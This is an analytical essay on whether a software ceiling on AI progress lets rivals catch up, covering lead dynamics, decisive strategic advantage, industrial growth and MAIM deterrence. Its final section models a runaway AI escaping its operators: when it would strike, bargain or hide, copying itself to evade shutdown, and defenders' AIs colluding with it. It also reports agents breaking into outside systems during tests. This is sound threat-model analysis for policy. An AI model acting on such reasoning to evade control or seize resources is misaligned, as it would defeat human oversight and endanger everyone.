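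If nobody knows the ceiling, it could be far higher than 12 orders of magnitude as well as far lower, so the admission does not favour sceptics of an intelligence explosion. Another reader noticed that the paper's high guesses multiplied to 14 orders of magnitude above the brain, not the 12 it reported. Davidson corrected the error and reran his model with the top of the range at 16 instead of 10. The chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year hardly changed, but the chance of fitting in more than ten rose by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 15 percent.

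A higher ceiling matters less if the software loop slows long before reaching it. Davidson thinks there is a good chance that the returns to research would fall below 1 during ten orders of magnitude of progress, even if they began above 1.

Past gains in training efficiency are only a rough guide to how much further AI can improve. Forethought noted that Epoch AI had found a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a system as good as GPT-2, but no examples of much larger gains over any period. A reader replied that such studies measure how much less computing a lab needs to reach an old level of performance, while the estimate concerns how much better a system the lab can train with the same computing. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument for a low ceiling.

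The same reader pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that early transistors had more room to improve because they were much worse than anything evolution had produced. But he also roughly calculated that Landauer's limit allows energy efficiency about six orders of magnitude higher than the brain's. Evolution evidently did not reach the physical limits of hardware, which makes it more plausible that it did not reach the limits of learning algorithms either.

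Another objection is that training data is limited. Much recent progress came from training ever larger models on text that people had already written, and AI researchers cannot find another internet's worth of it. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model, and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion. He replied that internet text is poorly suited to teaching practical skills, so AI systems might do better by designing their own training material.

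One reader with experience of many kinds of AI software also disliked treating AI software as a single quantity. A method that makes training cheaper may not make a system cheaper to run, and a method that works at one scale may fail at a hundred times that scale. Adding these gains together could hide that one of them had stopped.

Other researchers disagree about how close hardware is to a plateau. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argued that the physical difficulty of moving data to and from memory constrains further progress. Dan Fu of the AI cloud company Together AI replied that developers still waste much of the performance they have. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* reports that leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent.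 Using the full capacity would speed up training at most fivefold, which is less than one order of magnitude. Fu's figures are a good reason to doubt that progress must stop soon, but they are almost no evidence about a physical limit 12 orders of magnitude away.

### What could stop growth sooner

Physical limits would matter little if AI developers first ran out of power, chips, training data or money. Each of these is already scarce or could become so.

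Electricity supply is growing much more slowly than AI developers' demand for computing has grown in the past. If AI-focused data centres triple their electricity consumption in the five years to 2030, and graphics processors keep doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years, total AI computing would grow about 11-fold. If hardware spending and computing per dollar instead kept growing at the recent yearly rates given by Genewein and colleagues, total AI computing would grow about 740-fold. Developers could keep expanding their largest training runs for a while by giving them a bigger share of the total, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent.

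Better efficiency may not reduce the demand for power. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, thanks to better software and hardware. Yet reasoning, video generation and work by AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text request. Slow grid connections have led American developers to plan their own gas power stations, but gas turbines are scarce.

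High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI processors with data, is in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. More money can't increase supply until manufacturers have built new production lines, so a lab that wants more chips next year has to compete for those the existing lines can make.

Training data could also run short. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^29 operations would need about 6 × 10^14 tokens, some 60 times the 10^13 that large models now train on. In *Will scaling work*, an older essay written partly as a debate, the sceptic argued that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 operations and 100,000 times as much data as seemed to exist. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, since AI systems produce mathematical proofs after training runs that cannot have come anywhere near that size.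 But data is still a problem for skills that existing text covers poorly and computers cannot easily test.

Money may be the least predictable of the four. The largest technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and the IEA expects that figure to rise by another 75 percent in 2026, to at least $700 billion. Five companies now invest more than the world spends on developing oil and gas production. If their spending kept growing at 75 percent a year, it would exceed $6 trillion in 2030, several percent of the world's economic output. Companies can no longer pay for all the new data centres from their own funds, so they depend on lenders and shareholders who expect a return. If these investors lost confidence, spending could fall within months, even with power, chips and data still available.

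## Does a plateau let rivals catch up?

When the leader's growth stops, rivals who are still improving get closer, and if nothing stops them, they will eventually reach the same ceiling. But the leader might have enough time before then to make its advantage permanent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adopts this definition. The actor could be a country, a company or an AI, and it could have this ability without using it.

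It can be hard to tell whether a lead is decisive, even in hindsight. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. It never attacked the Soviet Union with them, but in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

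### How a ceiling limits the gap

A simple, made-up model illustrates how a ceiling affects a lead. Its numbers are not forecasts.

Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a month until it reaches a ceiling C orders of magnitude above the start. A rival follows the same path L months later, where L is the lag. If the ceiling is high enough, the gap between them changes in three stages:

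1. For the first L months only the leader advances, and the gap grows by g orders of magnitude a month.
2. Once the rival starts, both advance at the same speed, so the gap stays at g × L.
3. The leader reaches the ceiling after C/g months. The rival keeps advancing and catches up after L + C/g months.

If the leader reaches the ceiling before the rival has started, the gap grows to C and stays there until the rival starts. The largest gap is therefore the smaller of C and g × L. The table uses a lag of four months and ceilings of twelve and three orders of magnitude. Twelve is Forethought's midpoint for how much software can still improve, and three is the point at which software growth slows in one of its scenarios.

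| Speed of progress | Ceiling above the start | Largest gap | When the gap is largest | When the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude a year | A thousandfold | About twofold | Months 4 to 36 | Month 40 |
| One order of magnitude a year | A trillionfold | About twofold | Months 4 to 144 | Month 148 |
| One order of magnitude a month | A thousandfold | A thousandfold | Months 3 to 4 | Month 7 |
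| One order of magnitude a month | A trillionfold | Ten-thousandfold | Months 4 to 12 | Month 16 |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a rival four months behind the leader has almost half the leader's effective compute, however high the ceiling is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts recent growth at more than 30-fold a year when improvements made after training are included. Even at that rate, the rival would still have about a third of the leader's effective compute.

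At one order of magnitude a month, the ceiling matters much more. It limits the gap to a thousandfold in the third row and determines how long the gap lasts in the fourth. A leader that needed a hundredfold advantage to win would have it for three months with the lower ceiling and for a year with the higher one.

If a rival repeats the leader's path L months later, the gap at any moment is the progress that the leader made in the last L months. This holds even if growth is not steady, and in an intelligence explosion it would not be. The gap widens while the leader accelerates and closes after it plateaus. Forethought considers it conceivable that effective compute could double every day, partly because developers can make and test some improvements to a trained model within a day. A leader growing that fast would gain twelve orders of magnitude in about 40 days. If it then plateaued, it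 would stay a trillionfold ahead of a rival four months behind for almost three months, until the rival began the same growth.

### How far behind are rivals today?

The four-month lag in the table is a measurement that Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026). Anyone can download and run open models, but closed models are available only through the company that made them.

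Outsiders can compare only the models they can access. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so the leader's real lead could be longer. The lag also differs from rival to rival. Another closed company could be a few weeks behind, and a country with few chips could be much further behind than the developers of open models.

The measurement also comes from a period when companies published some of their methods and sold access to their best systems, which helped rivals follow. Forethought notes that OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques to build its reasoning model R1. If the leading companies stopped publishing and kept their best models to themselves, the lag would probably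 grow.

### Would a thousandfold lead be decisive?

A thousandfold gap in effective compute is about as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The leader would have systems roughly one generation ahead of its rival's, or could run many more copies of a system as good as the rival's best. How much power this gives the leader depends partly on how large it was to begin with.

In Grace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest share of the world's output if it became 10,000 times as productive. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant objected that the team would not have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal resources or concentrate on defeating armies. Christiano replied that a government was more likely to seize a very successful firm's assets than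 the firm was to get away with robbing the world. He allowed that if AI research suddenly became much more valuable than other resources, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent.

Today's leading developers are much larger than the team in Christiano's example. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need to become only a hundred times as productive to match an economy of $10 trillion. A decisive lead is therefore easier to imagine, although a government is also less likely to overlook a company of that size.

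Small forces with better technology have sometimes won. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec empire, and a few hundred more conquered the Inca empire. Participants in the discussion disagreed about how much technology contributed to these victories, because the Spaniards also had local allies, took rulers hostage and brought diseases to which they were immune. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said an AI could find human allies too, for example by advising one side in a war.

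A lack of time may limit the leader more than the size of its lead does. If the rival catches up in month 7, the leader can't build much before then, since a new chip factory takes years. It would have to break into its rivals' networks, persuade people, or use factories and weapons that already exist. Its rivals would have little time as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that faster technology does not speed up human thought or political institutions to the same degree. At ten times the historical speed, for example, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

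### Can a lead be decisive if progress is slower?

Many people who expect gradual progress also expect several competitors to stay close together. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue that slow growth makes this more likely, because developers would license their systems to others and competitors would have time to improve their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI with electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and today every developed country has electricity. The comparison holds only if AI is an ordinary transformative technology, which the post says it assumes.

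Bostrom thought that the leader might gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff, according to a reader's notes on *Superintelligence* (2020). He expected growth to become exponential after a crossover point, at which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, made a more detailed argument from military history:

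1. At several times since the Industrial Revolution, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily defeat planes 30 years older.
2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of it will take between three years and about four months.
3. Leaks, spying and pressure to earn money will not speed up nearly as much, because they depend on people and human institutions. DeepMind, for example, had already gone years without a profit.
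4. The leading project could therefore keep a lead of between four months and three years, and that could be decisive.

Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive advantage in this kind of world at 30 percent or more. In his example, the leader's lead shrinks from a year to six months, and he equates the six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. This is an arithmetic slip, because six months at 10 to 100 times the speed equals 5 to 50 years. The lead would therefore meet his 30-year standard only if progress sped up at least 60-fold.

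He later found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 100 ideas that no one else knows, and its rivals find 100 new ideas a year. The project is one year ahead. If its rivals become ten times as fast, they need only about five weeks to find 100 ideas. To stay a year ahead, the project would need 1,000 secret ideas.

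Kokotajlo compares the competitors to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. If each project makes all its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, most of the acceleration is like the effect of a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance then grows only a little, and the second car is soon much less than three seconds behind.

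The gap model is based on a constant lag of four months. With that lag, if progress speeds up from one order of magnitude a year to one a month and the ceiling is high, the gap grows from twofold to ten-thousandfold. But if shared ideas cause the whole speed-up, the lag could shrink to about ten days and the gap could stay at twofold.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it. He also thought a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. His correction matters most when many projects share their discoveries, and much less if one company's AI systems do nearly all of its research in secret, as they might in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

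A reader of the review added that competitors may improve at different things. One project could lead in many capabilities while another has an overwhelming lead in a single important one, such as defending computer networks. The model's single number for effective compute cannot represent this.

### Copying, secrecy and exclusion

In the model, the rival never learns from the leader. In practice, it could copy published methods, train its own system on the outputs of the leader's system, or steal the leader's trained system. A successful theft would immediately close even a ten-thousandfold software gap.

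Secrecy has often failed. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. But Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union needed another four years to build its own bomb, so stolen knowledge does not always let a rival catch up immediately. To use a stolen AI model, a rival would also need enough chips to run it.

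Automation could make secrets easier to keep. A LessWrong reply to Forethought, posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks and spying would become rare once AI systems did all the research. No human employee would know the important secrets, and a foreign government could not place a human spy in a team of AIs. It concludes that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if no one attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. This assumes that the AIs would not leak anything and that the leader's defences would improve faster than its rivals' methods of attack.

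The leader could also try to make the lag permanent. The rival in the model catches up because it keeps moving along the same path. It would stop if it lost access to chips, if sabotage destroyed its data centres or if the leader conquered it. A rival stuck four orders of magnitude below the ceiling would remain 10,000 times behind after the leader's growth had ended. Rivals could see this coming, which is one reason Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence would raise the risk of war between great powers.

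A plateau may also be temporary. If progress stalls for lack of an idea and the rival catches up before anyone finds it, the old leader starts the next period of growth with no advantage in software. Any advantage has to come from something else, such as a larger stock of chips.

### What matters once the software is equal

Once both sides reach the same limit on software efficiency, they differ only in computing power. Suppose the leader's software is a thousand times as efficient as the rival's, but the rival has ten times as much computing power. The leader then has a hundred times as much effective compute as the rival. Once the rival's software catches up, the rival has ten times as much as the leader.

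Adding computing power requires chips, energy and factories, and the companies with the best software do not own all of these. Forethought uses the three feedback loops to predict who would have power at each stage.

| What drives the growth | Who controls it | Countries most likely to take part | How concentrated power would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing AI chips and of the best algorithms | United States | Possibly very concentrated |
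| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for semiconductor firms | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | More widely spread |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | All of these, and many firms in mining, construction and energy | United States and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others | Widely spread |

Forethought expects software-driven growth to happen in the United States because most AI chips are there and most leading developers are American. If the software explosion were large enough, power could become concentrated in one company. More countries appear further down the table because more of the work is physical. China and Saudi Arabia, for example, may be able to expand their industry quickly because of their industrial base and permissive regulation.

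A software plateau would help some rivals much more than others. A country with many factories and power stations but slightly worse algorithms would gain the most, because algorithms would stop being the main difference. A small AI company whose only strength was its software might lose that advantage.

### Three ways growth could unfold

Forethought describes three scenarios it considers fairly plausible. They differ in how much growth software can provide before further growth has to come from chips and factories.

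In the *gradual* scenario, neither software nor chip technology can drive accelerating growth without more factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as AI and robots take over chip production, until effective compute doubles every few months or less. In the early years, a four-month lag would mean only about a twofold gap, so rivals would have a long time to build their own industry before a short lag could be dangerous.

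In the *bumpy* scenario, rapid software growth slows after a gain of about three orders of magnitude, and growth based on chips and factories starts slowly some time later. If the rapid growth took three months, this scenario would match the third row of the gap table. The leader would briefly be a thousand times ahead, and a rival with enough chips could catch up four months after the leader stopped. Unless the leader had used its lead by then, the next stage of the competition would depend on industry.

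The *rapid* scenario gives rivals the least opportunity. Software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the better AI then shortens the delays in developing and making chips. Industrial growth starts fast, before the software plateau has caused any noticeable slowdown. At one order of magnitude a month, a rival four months behind would have software 10,000 times worse than the leader's around when the leader began to expand its industry. If the leader also had the chips and the factories, the rival might never have a chance to catch up.

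Forethought notes that strategists have paid relatively little attention to two scenarios in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. Strategists who assume a sudden software explosion could neglect factories and power supply, which determine who wins if growth is gradual.

### How fast could industry grow?

A short head start matters less in industry than in software, because factories multiply more slowly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that pace, a country that automated four months before an equal rival would produce only about 26 percent more, and growing a thousandfold would take ten years.

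Estimates of how fast automated industry could grow compare the value of industrial equipment with the value of what it produces. If factories worth $1 billion can make $1 billion of new factories and machines a year, and robots can do all the work, the total can double in a year. Better designs and better management would shorten the doubling time, and shortages of materials would lengthen it.

Growth could become much faster later. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses an industrial explosion in three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally very small machines assemble products atom by atom. The paper also discusses the case for industry that doubles every week. At that rate, a country with a four-month head start would have more than 100,000 times as much industry as its rival. In another essay, Forethought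 notes that fruit fly populations can double within days, so physics allows brains, at least, to multiply that fast. But fruit flies can't run arbitrary programs as computer chips can, and machines that make general-purpose chips might take longer to double.

Current robot production is a long way from this. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives estimates for 2025.

| Type of robot | Number made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
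|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would take more than six years to reach 100 million a year. Epoch AI warns against relying on this growth rate because production started from a tiny base. In the most comparable cases of a sudden increase in demand, including mobilisation for the Second World War and drone production after the war in Ukraine began, production growth became 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. A similar speed-up would cut the doubling time for four-legged robots to between five and eight months.

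These estimates assume human engineers and managers run the factories, so they exclude any help from AI. But they suggest the first years after a software plateau would favour countries that already had large factories and many skilled workers. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI but still become dominant in industry. If AI directs human workers in the first phase, a country with a large manufacturing workforce would also have an advantage then.

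### Could one country outgrow all the others?

A leader might gain a decisive advantage through its economy alone, without attacking anyone. Forethought starts with countries that do not trade or copy one another's technology and whose economies follow the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the initial output and k is a constant. This is singular growth, so the larger economy also grows faster. If two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.05 per year, the larger one is three times the size of the other after five years and 11 times after nine.

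The smaller economy in this example always trails the larger one by ten years. If a limit on technology stopped both at the same level, the smaller one would catch up ten years after the larger one stopped, as in the gap model but with a much longer lag.

Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone had the same technology, the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar change would take the American share to about 70 percent.

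No country can make everything it needs. Semiconductor production, for instance, depends on firms in different countries. But even if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. It could accept a temporary loss to dominate later, or use the threat of ending trade to negotiate better terms. Forethought thinks the country would more plausibly reduce its trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

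The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that technology spreads. American AI could be most valuable when directing workers and machines in other countries. For example, it might tell German workers how to use existing German factories to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would then be in Germany. American companies would compete to sell such services, and Forethought doubts that the government could easily stop them.

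Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their current export controls on AI chips and so outgrew authoritarian countries. These allies could worry that some of them would later exclude the others in the same way, though a shared ideology or binding agreements could reduce that worry. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also outgrow the rest of the world by restricting the technology.

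A single company would find it harder. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival ended the monopoly. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. At one doubling a year, it would need more than eight and a half years, but in the gap table, the lead under the higher ceiling lasts only 16 months. Forethought considered it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a company would succeed. It later judged this somewhat more plausible, because a software intelligence explosion could produce AI good enough to shorten the doubling time.

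Forethought expects that a country with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that other countries would then catch up. The leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to take unowned resources, above all the sun's energy. Rivals that later matched its technology would still lack the sunlight its solar collectors had already captured. Forethought leaves open whether the first country to expand into space could take nearly everything. If each country could claim only a share in proportion to its economy, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the solar system's energy, and one that had briefly reached 90 percent would keep 90 percent of the energy after its rivals had caught up in technology.

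## Could rivals contain a runaway system that has stopped improving?

A runaway system is an AI that acts and gathers resources outside its operators' control. If it stopped improving, governments, companies and their own AI systems might be able to contain it. They would need to keep it from gaining enough computing power, money and machinery to overpower them, but they would not have to destroy every copy.

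Rivals' chances of containing the system depend on how its plateau compares with the takeover level, the capability at which one system could defeat all its rivals together. Nobody knows where that level is, and it rises as rivals improve, so a stalled system that could defeat everyone this year might lose to the same opponents next year.

### Strike, bargain or wait?

The table assumes that the system wants resources and weighs its chances sensibly.

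| Where the plateau lies | What rivals can do | If the system strikes early | If it bargains | If it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the takeover level | Cut off its hardware and keep improving their own AI | It probably loses, and reveals where it is | It may survive in some limited form | It gains only while it stays hidden |
| Near the takeover level | Combine quickly and play for time | It might win, and its chances are better now than later | Both sides could gain, but neither can trust the other | Its chances get worse as rivals catch up |
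| Far above the takeover level | Very little, unless they acted earlier | It probably wins | It may get what it wants without a costly war | It is safe until a rival nears the same ceiling |

A system stuck well below the takeover level would be like a very skilled criminal organisation, able to do great damage but not to win a war against everyone. Rivals with more chips could take their time, and the system would have good reasons to hide or to offer useful work in exchange for being left running. It could bargain harder if it could threaten something valuable, such as a power grid.

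If the plateau is far above the level needed for a takeover, rivals have to act while the system is still improving. After that, they could only hope that it preferred a deal, perhaps because a war would destroy factories it wanted to use. Rivals might eventually reach the same plateau, unless the system used its lead to take control of their chips.

A plateau near the takeover level gives the system the strongest reason to strike early. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon described the same problem between states. Suppose the system and its rivals are competing for resources worth 100, and a war would cost each side 10. The system has a 40 percent chance of winning today, but only 10 percent in a year, when its rivals will have caught up.

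Fighting today is worth 30 to the system (40 minus 10) and 50 to its rivals (60 minus 10). If the rivals gave the system 35 and kept 65, both would do better than in a war. But in a year, fighting would be worth nothing to the system, so its rivals could demand nearly everything back. If the system expects that, it does better to attack now. A deal could still work if the rivals started by handing over something they could not take back.

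The numbers are invented, and no AI has faced this choice, so the argument rests entirely on reasoning. A real system might have goals that make it indifferent to its survival, or it might misjudge its chances, since no reasoner could predict a war in detail.

### What a stalled system needs in order to grow

Once its software has reached its limit, a system can grow only by getting more or better hardware. If it had secretly taken over 1 percent of the power that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, it would have about 190 megawatts. To grow tenfold with the same kind of chips, it would need 1.9 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

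Growth on this scale is hard to hide and easy to interrupt. The national security paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments can trace advanced chips and the data centres that hold them, and should guard the chips much as they guard the material for nuclear weapons. Only a few firms can make such chips or the machines that print them. Governments could stop deliveries or cut the power to a site without matching the system's intelligence.

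Rivals could also combine their computing power. Suppose the system's software is 10,000 times as efficient as theirs, but it has only 1 percent of the world's AI chips. It then has about 100 times as much effective compute as all of them together. If the rivals' software becomes ten times as efficient each month, as in the fast version of the gap model, they catch up in effective compute after two months. After four months, their software is as efficient as the system's, and they have 99 times as much effective compute.

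The calculation treats the rivals as a single actor, which is optimistic. The system would need to delay agreement among them for only a few months. A company that had lost control of its AI might hide the fact for weeks. A government might hope to use the system against its enemies, or wait for another country to fight it. Shutting down data centres would also hurt the hospitals, banks and armies that depended on them, so leaders would want strong evidence first.

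### Quality against numbers

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of battle that show how numbers can make up for quality. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and let a and b measure how effectively one unit on each side destroys enemy units.

In the first model, every unit can fire at any enemy it chooses, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing:

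dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

The sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB². Under this rule, called the square law, numbers matter a great deal because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

In the second model, units fight one on one or fire blindly into an area. Extra units then don't bring this double benefit, and the sides are evenly matched when aA = bB, a condition called the linear law.

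| Effectiveness of each of the system's units, compared with a rival's | Rival units needed per system unit, square law | Rival units needed per system unit, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 10,000 |

The square law also shows how much a coalition could gain by acting together. Suppose a system has 100 units, each 50 times as effective as a rival unit, and ten rivals have 100 units each. If the system fights the rivals one at a time, it defeats all ten and has 89 units left. If they attack together, they destroy it and keep about 707 of their 1,000 units. Under the linear law, the system wins either way and keeps 80 units.

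These are toy models, and it is unclear whether either would describe a conflict between AI systems. Analysts found that neither law fitted the daily records of the Battle of Kursk well. In a computer network, one flaw can disable every machine that runs the same program, and an AI can replace lost copies in minutes. Also, a system with ten times the effective compute would not necessarily be ten times as effective in a fight.

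### Why containment might fail

A system that planned ahead would copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI outside human control could spread across scattered data centres, so that closing one would achieve little. If it had 1,000 copies and investigators had a 99 percent chance of finding each one, they should expect to miss about ten. If the searches were independent, their chance of finding every copy would be about 0.004 percent.

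A few surviving copies are much less dangerous than 1,000, as long as they cannot get more hardware. They could hide on ordinary computers, but slow connections would make it hard to run or train a large model there. Scattered copies would be more useful for keeping the system alive and attacking others than for making it grow. Containment would have to be permanent, because any copy that later gained access to a large data centre could restart the system's growth.

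Attack may also be easier than defence, because a network's owner has to close every way in and an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that much critical infrastructure runs on old software that operators are slow to repair. They expect biological attacks to favour the attacker too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2026, AI agents from more than one company broke into outside systems during tests. These incidents show that agents can carry out attacks nobody requested, but not that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down.

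Amodei's warning leaves out one advantage that a plateau gives defenders. An attacker that has stopped improving can find only certain kinds of flaw. Defenders with equally good AI could find and repair the same flaws in their own systems, after which the attacker would need new targets. This would take an enormous amount of work. Anthropic alone found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Diario TI's report on Amodei's second essay. Repairs would also do little against a new disease or an attack that persuaded people to give the attacker access.

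Defenders may not have time to make these repairs before AI finds new weaknesses. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models discovered a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs far too much computing power to be practical, but it worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group.

The defenders would also depend on their own AI systems, which might not help them. Developers train their models in similar ways on similar data, so a flaw that made one system escape could exist in the others. Suppose five rivals each have an AI with a 20 percent chance of refusing to help or joining the runaway system. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 0.03 percent. If one shared flaw would make all five fail together, the chance is 20 percent. Nobody has measured how strongly such failures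 would be correlated across companies.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed using trusted AI systems to monitor and restrain untrusted ones. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, the trusted systems would have to stay ahead to keep the others below the level at which they could endanger the world. Barak thinks this would require a cap on the rate of progress, but he does not know how to set or enforce one. A natural plateau would provide a cap, but it would help only if the trusted systems reached it first or if it lay below the dangerous level.

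### Threatening sabotage in advance

States could try to prevent the whole situation by threatening any project that might produce a dominant or runaway system. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that built and controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals. If it lost control, the system could endanger everyone.
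2. In both cases, rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means, from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.
4. Each state knows that its rivals would respond in this way, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Under MAIM, states threaten to destroy a rival's AI project, not to punish the rival afterwards as in nuclear deterrence, so the sabotage has to come early enough to work. To lower the risk of war, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree in advance on how to rank responses by severity, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect one another's projects.

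The proposal has had many critics. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, argues in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence requires rivals to be able to detect some stage of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent AI that is smarter than humans. A huge new data centre would be easy to see, but a software breakthrough inside an existing one might not be. If software improved by twelve orders of magnitude in 40 days, a government that took six weeks to confirm the evidence would act too late.

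*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but identifies several weaknesses in deterrence. It argues that sabotage could not plausibly do more than slow progress down, and could escalate into a military conflict. Better protection of AI projects could make escalation more likely. If the projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert methods, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and a state would have to choose between starting a war and doing nothing.

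In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also doubts that mutual sabotage would give states the stability they got from nuclear deterrence. The LessWrong post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which no side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

A simple calculation suggests that whether the threat of sabotage deters a state depends on how reliable the sabotage is. Suppose that a state would gain 100 from a successful bid for dominance and lose 20 if rivals sabotaged it. If sabotage works half the time, the bid is worth 40 on average (50 minus 10), so the threat fails to deter it. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, the average is −8 (10 minus 18), so the state does better to hold back. With these numbers, sabotage must work more than about 83 percent of the time to deter the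 bid. The post is therefore too sweeping, but states would need very reliable sabotage, and nobody has shown that they have it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that states would consider sabotage with or without a doctrine, so it is better to add rules and safeguards that make their behaviour predictable. This is a good answer to critics who object to sabotage in general, but it does not show that a state could detect a dangerous project early enough for a threat to deter it.

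Deterrence is also of limited use once a system has escaped, because it relies on threatening a government that can order its project to stop, and a runaway system would not obey that order. Rivals could still threaten the data centres the system runs on, but this would deter it only if it had few copies elsewhere.

### How the height of the ceiling changes the case for sabotage

A state has less reason to sabotage a project that physics or some other obstacle will soon stop. Suppose that domination by a rival would cost it 100, that sabotage and its consequences would cost 10, and that sabotage works half the time. If p is the chance that the project would otherwise reach the takeover level, sabotage is worthwhile when

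p × 0.5 × 100 > 10,

which means that p must be above 20 percent.

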